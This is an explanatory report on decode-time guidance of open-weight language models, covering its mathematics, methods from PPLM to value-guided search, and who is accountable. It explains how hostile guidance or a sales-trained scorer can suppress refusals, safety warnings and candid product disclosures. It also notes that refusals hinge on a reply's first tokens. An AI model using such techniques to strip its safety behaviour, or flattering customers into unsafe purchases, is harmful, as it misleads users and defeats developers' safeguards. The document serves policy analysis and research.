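# Governing open-weight AI models whose behaviour can be changed during decoding

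## Open weights, decoding and the parties involved

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever runs one also controls its decoding, the step that turns the model's numerical output into text, and can change the model's behaviour at that step without changing its parameters. In decode-time guidance, for example, a second model scores candidate words as the first model generates text, and the scores affect which words come out. A shop might use guidance to keep its chatbot polite, while someone else might use it to suppress the refusals and warnings that the developer trained in. Most policy writing on open-weight models concerns people who retrain them, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the result when somebody changes only the decoding.

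### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A language model is in effect one very long calculation, and its weights are numbers used in it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights capture what a model has learned. A model can have a great many weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class.

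Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can run and examine these models, but they cannot rebuild them from scratch.

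Language models handle text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, the calculation yields one number, a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, which usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is set in the software running the model and not in the weights. The software then samples a token, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

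Suppose a customer asks a hardware shop's online assistant whether a gas patio heater is safe to use in a closed conservatory. It isn't, because the heater gives off carbon monoxide. Pretend that only three tokens could open the reply, with invented logits of 4, 2 and 1:

| First token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| "Only" | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
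| "Yes" | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

The weights are the same in every column, but the dangerous opening goes from about one reply in four hundred to one in seven. The first token is especially important because every later token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "Yes" will probably continue to reassure. Temperature flattens or sharpens all the probabilities together. Guidance is more selective. It takes the base distribution, meaning the probabilities the unguided model assigns, and raises or lowers particular candidates according to the second model's scores.

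### Safety training, and the safeguards around a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. At that stage, the model will continue a threat as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it further to make some continuations more likely than others. They show it examples of good replies and collect judgements about which of two replies is better. Many use those judgements to train a reward model, which scores how well a text meets some preference, and then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

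Safety training of this kind produces safety behaviour, such as refusing a request for help with a weapon, warning about a heater, or disclosing that the customer is talking to a machine. This behaviour depends on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. After a dangerous request, the tokens that open a refusal have a very high probability and the alternatives a very low one, but the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the unwanted reply is rare but still possible.

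Filters and monitoring are separate programs placed around the model. The developer of a closed model, which customers can reach only through the company's servers, can screen requests and replies with classifiers, keep logs, and ban accounts. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that such measures depend on controlling access to the model, so a developer cannot apply them universally once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, though people who hold them can often reverse it easily. A developer can also publish a filter alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing, but add that anyone running the model can trivially disable the filter.

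The serving layer is everything between the weights and the user, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), filters, guidance and sampling settings. The developer of a closed model runs most of this layer, but whoever downloads an open-weight model controls the layer for their own copy.

### What a developer gives up on release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, patch it or recall it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest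 public library of models.

Removing a model from a site like Hugging Face still does some good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that removal is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but that a determined person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. For some users this is an advantage. AISI lists, as one attraction of open weights, that a business can build on a model its supplier cannot change or retire.

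### From developer to customer

Several parties handle the hardware shop's assistant before a customer uses it. A developer trains the model and publishes the weights. A small software firm, the modifier, downloads them and fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, on customer-service conversations. The firm then compresses the model to run on cheaper machines and uploads its own version. A host stores that version for download. Other hosts run open-weight models on their own hardware and charge by the token, and the shop, which has no server room, rents from one of these. The shop is the deployer, the party that runs the model for a purpose and decides how to decode its output. It writes a system prompt containing its catalogue, picks a temperature, and adds guidance that favours short, cheerful replies mentioning items in stock. The user is the customer with the conservatory.

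Suppose the model replies that the heater will be lovely in there and doesn't mention carbon monoxide. The developer can show that the model, as published, nearly always warns about it. The modifier's fine-tuning may have weakened this behaviour. Casper and colleagues note that even fine-tuning with innocent aims can do that. The shop's guidance towards short, cheerful replies may have suppressed the warning, although nobody at the shop wanted that. The sampling temperature may also have contributed. The customer sees only the reply, and each business in the chain knows mainly its own part in producing it.

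The parties also overlap in practice. A hobbyist with a good graphics card can be modifier, deployer and user at once, and a host may put its own filters around the models it runs. Bengio and colleagues use "AI developer" for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts a system, which would include the modifier and arguably the shop. In the narrower sense that keeps the parties distinct, the developer is the organisation that trained the model and released its weights. The practical burden of running the model safely falls on whoever deploys it. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running a downloaded model have to manage access controls, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement themselves. A hardware shop is unlikely to have staff dedicated to this work.

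### Who makes open-weight models, and how good they are

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM (from Z.ai), Kimi (Moonshot AI), DeepSeek (from the company of the same name) and Qwen (Alibaba). The leading American model, Ergo, is newer. Amazon released its weights on 1 December 2026.

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight leader's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177. The lag behind the true frontier could be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models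 they kept to themselves. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found a similar average lag of four months for 2026 up to the spring.

The lag looks somewhat longer for hacking. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure came from short, self-contained tasks and the higher one from simulated company networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack without help. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the lag at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in that estimate. The two estimates don't show that the gap widened over the summer, because they used different tests and models.

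A model can also be near the frontier in general ability but well behind it in hacking. In July the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber ability. Unlike training a model to refuse, this precaution targets what the model can do rather than what it is inclined to do.

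A model six months behind the frontier can still be harmful, because the frontier has moved so fast. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a popular browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. In AISI's tests, safeguards barely hindered the open-weight models.

### What open weights are good for

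The case for publishing weights is strong, and several of the people most worried about the risks make it themselves. Some safety research is impossible without the weights, including part of AISI's work on looking inside models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 with letting independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's statements against the model itself, though only partly when the training data stays secret.

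Privacy is a more everyday reason to use open weights. A hospital or law firm can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending records to anyone. Local control also appeals to people whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on the phone.

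Competition is most visible in prices. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two models performed about equally well on AISI's short tasks. These figures are based on advertised prices, and actual computing costs may differ.

People disagree about how to weigh all this against the risks. A common approach is to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Bengio and colleagues consider this approach reasonable but warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together increase risk substantially.

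### Fine-tuning and the questions it leaves open

Policy writers know that people alter downloaded models, but they mostly have in mind fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe safeguards failing through fine-tuning or jailbreaking, which usually means writing prompts to get round a refusal. Bengio and colleagues discuss malicious fine-tuning, undoing earlier safety training and removing protective code. Casper and colleagues discuss tampering more broadly, but most of their examples involve fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions steering and changes made at the moment of use only in passing.

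The emphasis is understandable because fine-tuning produces a new file, and people upload such files where researchers can count them. Casper and colleagues know of thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Guidance does not change the published file, so a rule that depends on whether somebody modified the model could miss guidance altogether.

Bengio and colleagues already find it unclear who should be held accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends. Accountability is even less clear when the weights are exactly as the developer published them and the harm came from a scoring model that a second company wrote, a third company hosted and a shop switched on. Testing is also difficult, because a developer cannot take back published weights and so has only one chance to test them before release. It must decide whether to test the model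 as published or with hostile guidance attached, and it is unclear whether testing with hostile guidance would reveal anything that testing with hostile fine-tuning would not. Lawmakers have long dealt with knowledge that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, and with products that owners alter or fit with other people's attachments. Some of the resulting rules may suit a model whose behaviour depends on what its deployer connects to it.

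## How a second model steers a frozen one during decoding

A frozen model, one whose weights stay unchanged, already writes fluent and relevant replies. A deployer who attaches a scoring function to it wants the replies to score higher while staying fluent and relevant. One formula describes the best compromise between these aims, and most guidance methods approximate it.

### The formula

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a complete reply, $p(y\mid x)$ the probability of that reply under the base distribution, and $r(x,y)$ its score, or reward. Imagine a deployer who can choose any distribution $q$ over replies. Maximising the average reward and nothing else would be a mistake. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best $q$ would then put all its probability on the single top-scoring reply. The usual remedy is to subtract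 a penalty for leaving the base distribution:

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$ over replies drawn from $q$. It is zero when $q$ equals $p$, and it grows as $q$ gives more probability to replies that the base model rarely produces. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

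To find the best $q$, write the divergence out as a sum and gather everything under one logarithm:

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution but does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

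The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $q$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $J$ is largest when $q=p^*$. This best compromise multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

The same algebra applies to retraining. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to make a model prefer high-reward replies normally maximises $J$ too, except that $q$ has to be a distribution the network can produce with some setting of its weights. Since $J(q)$ equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the distance to $p^*$, training the weights to raise $J$ moves the model towards $p^*$. Korbak and colleagues prove this equivalence and describe decoding-time methods as the other way to reach $p^*$. With the same reward and the same $\beta$, any given reply would be equally likely under exact guidance and perfect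 retraining, so nobody could tell the two apart from their replies alone.

Neither route reaches $p^*$ exactly in practice, because training can stop short of it and guidance has to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this failure from a badly chosen target. If a shop rewards cheerfulness when it wanted helpfulness, a more accurate decoding method will only bring the model's output closer to the wrong target.

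### The shop assistant's next phrase

Suppose a customer asks the hardware shop's assistant about a cordless drill whose battery runs down quickly. The next phrase can admit the drawback, stay neutral or praise the drill. The base model gives these options probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the shop's reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. A larger guidance strength, defined as $\lambda = 1/\beta$, gives the scores more weight.

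At $\lambda=2$ the multipliers are $e^0=1$, $e^2\approx7.39$ and $e^4\approx54.6$. Multiplying gives 0.70, 1.85 and 2.73, which add up to 5.28. Dividing each by 5.28 gives the guided probabilities:

| Next phrase | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the drawback | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Stays neutral | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Praises the drill | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

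The assistant's candid replies fell from seven in ten to about one in eight, and praise rose from one reply in twenty to about half.

The formula also shows why the assistant doesn't praise the drill every time. With $\lambda=2$, and so $\beta=0.5$, constant praise would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.50, for a net score of 0.50. The unguided model gets a reward of 0.35 and no penalty. The mixture in the $\lambda=2$ column has the highest net score, 0.83, from a reward of 1.38 and a penalty of 0.55.

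The size of a reward has no meaning by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that in the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two scores predicts which reply a person will prefer. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring reply. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. But multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that a deployer ran guidance "at strength 2" unless it also identifies the scorer.

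### From whole replies to single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the formula concerns complete replies. Most guidance methods bridge the gap with a simple rule. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give its general form. For each candidate token $y_t$, the software computes

$$\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\, s(x,y_{\le t})$$

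where $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, $y_{\le t}$ is the same text with the candidate added, and $s$ is the score. The totals then take the place of the logits in the softmax. A system prompt, by contrast, changes what the model reads and leaves this step alone.

The rule would be exact if $s$ measured the right thing. Working out the next-token probabilities that $p^*$ implies gives

$$p^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{endings}}\!\left[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\right]$$

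where the average runs over every way the base model might finish the reply after that token. Nobody can compute this average directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, the number of possible endings has 470 digits. Chittepu and colleagues note that token-level methods therefore don't match the ideal next-token probabilities.

Scores for unfinished text can be badly wrong. "You won't" might be the start of "You won't regret buying it" or of "You won't get through a whole shelf on one charge". A reward model trained on complete replies has no sound basis for scoring those two words, but the rule requires a score. The drill example avoided this problem by treating each phrase as a finished choice. Guidance methods differ mainly in how they avoid it, and the simplest is to wait until the reply is complete before scoring it.

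### Choosing among finished replies

In best-of-n selection, the software samples $n$ complete replies from the frozen model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. This method doesn't need the frozen model's logits, so it works on closed models as well as open ones. The reward model scores whole texts, as its makers intended.

Picking the top scorer is closely related to the formula. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models ...* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that best-of-n asymptotically optimises the same penalised objective. An even closer match is a softer version that draws $n$ replies and picks one at random, with each reply's chance proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of the chosen reply approaches $p^*$.

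Generating sixteen replies takes roughly sixteen times the computing of one, though a server can generate them in parallel. The method depends on the base model producing a reply worth choosing. If one reply in twenty praises the drill, the chance that at least one does is 56% in a batch of 16 and 96% in a batch of 64. A reply that the base model writes once in a million attempts will almost never turn up.

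### Steering with classifiers, 2019 to 2021

Early work on guidance mostly tried to control sentiment, topic or rudeness in models that are tiny by current standards. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) described a system called PPLM, whose scorer could be as simple as a list of words on a topic or a classifier with about a thousand trainable numbers. Before choosing each token, the software calculated a small change to the model's internal activations that would raise the text's score, applied it, and repeated this three to ten times. Like activation steering today, PPLM changed the activations but left the weights alone. Setting the strength of the changes to zero restored the original model's behaviour.

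All those updates made PPLM very slow. *GeDi*, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), changed only the output probabilities. Its scorer was a small language model trained on labelled text, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. At each step, the software ran the scorer on the reply so far, once with each label, and compared the two probabilities for every candidate token. Bayes' rule then gave the probability that the text was positive with each candidate added. An ordinary classifier would have had to reread the text with each candidate, which takes tens of thousands of runs per token.

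Krause and colleagues timed the methods on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The model took 0.060 seconds per token unguided, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. For the 256-token passages they generated, that comes to about 15 seconds, 24 seconds and 13 minutes.

Yang and Klein (2021) addressed the problem of unfinished text more directly in *FUDGE*. They took complete texts with known labels, cut each one off at every point, and trained a classifier to predict the final label from the fragment. During decoding, the software took the base model's 200 most likely next tokens and multiplied each token's probability by the classifier's prediction for the fragment ending in that token.

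In one test of FUDGE, GPT-2 had to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets in iambic pentameter. One line had to rhyme with "fear", and the guided model wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The word "clear" would already have fitted after "That's", the seventh syllable, but the model wrote "pretty" first, which put the rhyme on the tenth. FUDGE met all the formal requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version fine-tuned for the task and 0% for the unguided model.

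FUDGE has an unusually close connection to the formula. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a finished text has the desired property, and $\lambda$ is 1, then the average over endings, which nobody can compute directly, equals the probability that a fragment will turn into a text with that property. A perfect classifier, trained on the base model's own writing, would make the token-level rule exact. Real classifiers make mistakes, and considering only the top 200 candidates adds another error, so Yang and Klein rightly promise no guarantee.

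### Experts and anti-experts

A scorer doesn't have to be a classifier. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used two language models, an expert trained on text with the wanted quality and an anti-expert trained on text without it. At each step, all three models read the reply so far and produce logits, which the software combines:

$$z+\alpha\,(z^+-z^-)$$

Here $z$ comes from the base model, $z^+$ from the expert and $z^-$ from the anti-expert, while $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$. A token's score rises if the expert scores it higher than the anti-expert does. Both models may score a word such as "cinematic" highly only because they were trained on film reviews, and this shared effect largely cancels out.

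The expert and anti-expert can be much smaller than the model they steer. Liu and colleagues also guided one version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, although the service returned probabilities for only the top 100 tokens. Guidance therefore predates current open-weight models and can work without open weights if the model's provider exposes token probabilities. Anyone who runs a downloaded model has the probabilities for every token.

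Liu and colleagues used DExperts to reduce offensive language. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to about 13%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 25 to 32. This suggests the text became a little less natural, but human raters judged it as fluent as the original.

### Predicting how a reply will end

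Later methods aimed at general human preferences instead of a single label such as "positive". Reward-guided search, which the 2024 method ARGS made popular, runs an ordinary reward model on the reply so far with each promising candidate continuation added. It needs no new training, but it relies on scores for unfinished text, which reward models are poorly suited to produce.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) compares ARGS, which searches token by token, with best-of-64 on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On a hard multiple-choice reasoning test, the model scored 44.1% unguided, 51.4% with ARGS and 52.5% with best-of-64. On helpfulness, as judged by another AI model, the scores were 8.03, 8.12 and 8.67. ARGS thus achieved most of best-of-64's gain in reasoning but little of its gain in helpfulness, perhaps because it is hard to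 tell from half a reply whether the whole will be helpful.

The principled solution is to train a value function, a model that reads an unfinished text and predicts the reward the finished text will receive. Controlled decoding is the best-known method of this kind. It has the frozen model write many texts, scores each one when it is complete, and trains the value function to predict those scores from the unfinished versions. The value function then guides new text much as FUDGE's classifier does.

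*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to agents, which are models that take a series of actions. In one test, the agent had to find and buy a suitable product in a simulated online shop. The researchers ran 15 copies of the agent in parallel, used a value function to judge each copy's progress, and periodically dropped the unpromising copies and duplicated the good ones. With a frozen Llama model as the agent, a single run scored 0.159, the best of 15 independent runs scored 0.562, and the guided runs scored 0.625. Most of the improvement came from trying 15 times, and the value function added a smaller but consistent amount.

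The method lowered performance where the agent was already strong. On a crafting game, GPT-5.1 scored 0.889 with plain best-of-15 and 0.790 with guidance. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's confident play gave the value function too little variety to learn from, and that the function therefore discarded runs that would have succeeded.

On a set of simulated science experiments, guidance with 25 parallel runs beat a version of the same three-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fully retrained with reinforcement learning. All the guidance experiments ran on a workstation with two desktop graphics cards, while retraining needed a machine with eight data-centre chips. This result comes from one benchmark, and the guided agent needs 25 runs every time it is used. Still, it fits the theory that guidance and retraining lead to the same behaviour.

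Autoregressive reward models, which GenARM introduced for text in 2024, remove the need to score candidates one by one. The scorer is itself a small language model, trained so that the sum of its log-probabilities over a reply is higher for replies people prefer. A single run gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software combines it with the base model's probability:

$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

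where $\pi_r$ is the scorer's own probability for the token.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same design in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* to stop models from inventing things when they describe photographs. Training their scorer took 0.4 hours, while retraining the image model took 6.8 to 16.4 hours across the three methods they compared. The scorer had 1.5 billion parameters and guided models many times its size, including some from different families.

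The extra work varies greatly between these methods. For a reply of 200 tokens, it comes to roughly this:

| Method | Source of the score | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | Reward model reading finished replies | 15 more replies and 16 runs of the reward model |
| PPLM | Small classifier and its gradients | 600 to 2,000 updates to the main model's activations |
| GeDi | One small model with two labels | 400 runs of the small model |
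| FUDGE | Classifier trained on fragments | Up to 40,000 scores from a very light classifier |
| DExperts | Expert and anti-expert | 400 runs of small models |
| Reward-guided search, 10 candidates | Ordinary reward model reading fragments | 2,000 runs of the reward model |
| Autoregressive reward model | Small language model | 200 runs of the small model |

These counts don't translate directly into seconds, because one run of a large reward model can take hundreds of times as much computation as one of FUDGE's scores. But they explain why researchers moved towards scorers that can rate the whole vocabulary at once.

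### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work combines guidance with speculative decoding, an established method in which a small model drafts text quickly and a large one checks it. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) applies this combination to mathematical and scientific problems. The small model drafts several versions of the next step in a solution. The software scores each draft with a process reward model, which is trained to judge partial solutions, and adjusts the score according to how likely the large model would have been to write that step. It then picks a draft using the soft version of best-of-n. If the chosen draft scores too low, the software discards all the drafts and the large model writes the step instead.

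With 16 drafts per step and Qwen3 models, this method produced 51% more steps per second than running soft best-of-n on the large model throughout, but its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. The software accepted over 90% of the small model's steps. Across the tests, the method cut the time to a finished answer by up to 28%.

Geuter and colleagues also prove that the method approaches $p^*$ for each step as the number of drafts grows. But with the guidance strength they used, 20 for rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case guarantee would require more than $10^{17}$ drafts per step, and they tried at most 256, so the benchmark results are better evidence that the method works.

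Best-of-n draws each reply independently, so it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. Kanai and colleagues' method does. It adds random nudges to the numbers from which the model computes its logits, then concentrates later attempts around the nudges that led to high rewards. It reached higher rewards than best-of-n with the same number of samples. It also needed no training, whereas an earlier method that nudged a model's internal numbers had used 349,000 prompts to train its value function. Lin and Zhang reduce computation in a different way, by intervening only where the model is uncertain about the next token.

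The recent method that needs the least computation uses no second model. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each token appears in, for example, polite and impolite messages, and stores the results in a table. During decoding, the software looks up the model's most likely candidates and adds a fixed bonus to those most typical of the desired style. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the replies matched the intended reading level 84.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% for GeDi, 35.1% for DExperts and 37.1% for asking in the prompt. For politeness, the table method scored 77.2%, GeDi 22.1%, DExperts 68.8% and prompting 56.7%.

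The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, because An and colleagues used versions of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. A table also doesn't take context into account, so it probably works better for steering style than content. The result still matters for writing rules, because a rule that defines guidance as the use of a "second model" would not cover a table of word counts.

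Best-of-n is the oldest of these methods, but it can still compete with newer ones. Chittepu and colleagues combined a reward for helpfulness with a penalty for harmfulness and used the result to guide several decoding methods. Best-of-n did best and came close to models fine-tuned for the same purpose, so it may still be the right choice for a deployer with computing power to spare.

A suitable scorer can also be harder to find than a decoding method. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) surveyed downloadable reward models for computer code and found that most could score only finished programs. None of the rest, which could score partial programs, met all the requirements, so the experiments used a scorer trained on mathematics. Accuracy fell in both tests that used this scorer to guide code generation.

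### The scorer sets the direction

The derivation is the same whether the reward $r$ measures politeness, accuracy, sales or anything else. Flipping the sign of the guidance strength $\lambda$ reverses the effect. With the same scores for the drill but $\lambda=-2$, the assistant admits the drawback 95% of the time and praises the drill about once in 800 replies.

Liu and colleagues ran essentially this experiment. They trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, using about 4,000 reviews for each, and gave GPT-2 neutral openings that it continued positively half the time without steering. At a steering strength of 3.2, 94% of the continuations were positive, compared with fewer than 4% at −3.2 with the same pair of models. Perplexity rose by about the same amount in both cases, so negative steering was no harder than positive steering.

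The same arithmetic can serve different purposes. *SyRuP* (2026) uses token scores to make a model follow its system prompt more closely. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies the formula to a recommender system, where the candidates are codes for items and the scorer has learned from users' positive and negative feedback. An and colleagues used one procedure to build their politeness tables for polite, neutral and impolite writing. The penalty for harmfulness that Chittepu and colleagues added uses guidance to promote safety, while adversarial guidance uses the same arithmetic with a score chosen to weaken safety behaviour.

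A deployer can also steer a model in a harmful direction without meaning to. Suppose the hardware shop buys a scorer trained on past chats, with a high reward for each one that ended in a sale. Customers who heard about the weak battery tended to leave, so the scorer gives candid replies low marks. At the $\lambda$ the shop has chosen, those marks steer the assistant away from candour, even if the system prompt tells it to be honest. A scorer like the one Chen and colleagues designed can work with many language models, so the firm that built it may not have known which one it would guide, and the language model's developer may never have heard of the scorer. Only the shop chose to combine the two, and it did so to increase sales.

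## What guidance can and cannot change in a released model

Guidance can easily change a model's willingness, which is its tendency to write some of the replies it is capable of rather than others. With some exceptions, guidance has much less effect on ability, which is whether the model can write a reply at all. The shop's scorer could stop the assistant mentioning a weak battery because the assistant could already write praise for a drill, but it could not make the assistant quote the right torque for a drill that never appeared in its training data. Refusals, warnings and disclosures depend mostly on willingness, but a deployer who wants dangerous technical help from a model needs both willingness and ability.

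### Reweighting what is already there

Guidance multiplies each reply's base probability by a factor that depends on the reply's score, so a reply with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under guidance. Chittepu and colleagues make this a condition of their optimisation problem. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but sampling software often does, because many settings discard all but the few dozen most likely tokens. Guidance applied after this cut cannot restore a discarded token.

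Small probabilities matter more in practice. Suppose that after a dangerous request, a model opens with something other than a refusal once in 1,000 replies. To make the two openings equally likely, guidance needs a score gap of 6.9 at $\lambda=1$, or about 3.5 at $\lambda=2$. The opening largely determines whether the model refuses. By contrast, suppose a useful answer needs fifty technical details that the model hasn't learned, and it would get each one right one time in twenty. The chance of getting them all right is $20^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{65}$. Guidance would have to correct the model on all fifty details, and the scorer would have to identify the right one each time.

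These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that refusals depend heavily on a reply's first words. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version whose internal activations they had shifted towards compliance. They ran both versions over 125 harmful replies written by another model and measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed. The gap was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits the "shallow safety alignment" hypothesis that safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. The pattern may be weaker in newer models, because Llama-3 dates from 2024 and developers can train a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply.

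The replies a deployer can obtain also depend on their access to the model. Someone who can only request complete replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 reply. Token-level guidance can require far less sampling. If a reply depends on three choices, each with a probability of one in 100, sampling whole replies takes a million attempts on average, while searching at each choice separately takes about 300 candidates in all. This advantage disappears if the scorer can't identify a good choice until much later.

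Searching this way requires token probabilities, or at least the ability to draw and reject individual tokens. If the hardware shop's host returns only finished text, the shop is limited to methods such as best-of-n, which can be slow. When Lin and Zhang ran best-of-64 with an eight-billion-parameter model on a hard reasoning test, it took almost 13 minutes per question.

### When the guide has knowledge of its own

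Some scorers are language models, and one with knowledge the base model lacks can guide it to a correct answer. Suppose the base model gives the right next token a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.5, while the guide gives them 0.9 and 0.001. With $\lambda=1$, the products are 0.0009 and 0.0005, so the right token is ahead. With $\lambda=2$, it is ahead by a factor of about 1,600, and the guide is in effect determining the answer.

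Lin and Zhang's method goes beyond reweighting. Where the frozen model is uncertain, the software uses the reward model's gradients to find a token that should raise the score, and inserts it even if the frozen model was unlikely to choose it. The frozen model then continues from the inserted token. At Lin and Zhang's recommended setting, just under 10% of the tokens in a reply are inserted this way. The zero-probability limit doesn't apply to such methods, although the frozen model still has to be able to continue the text coherently.

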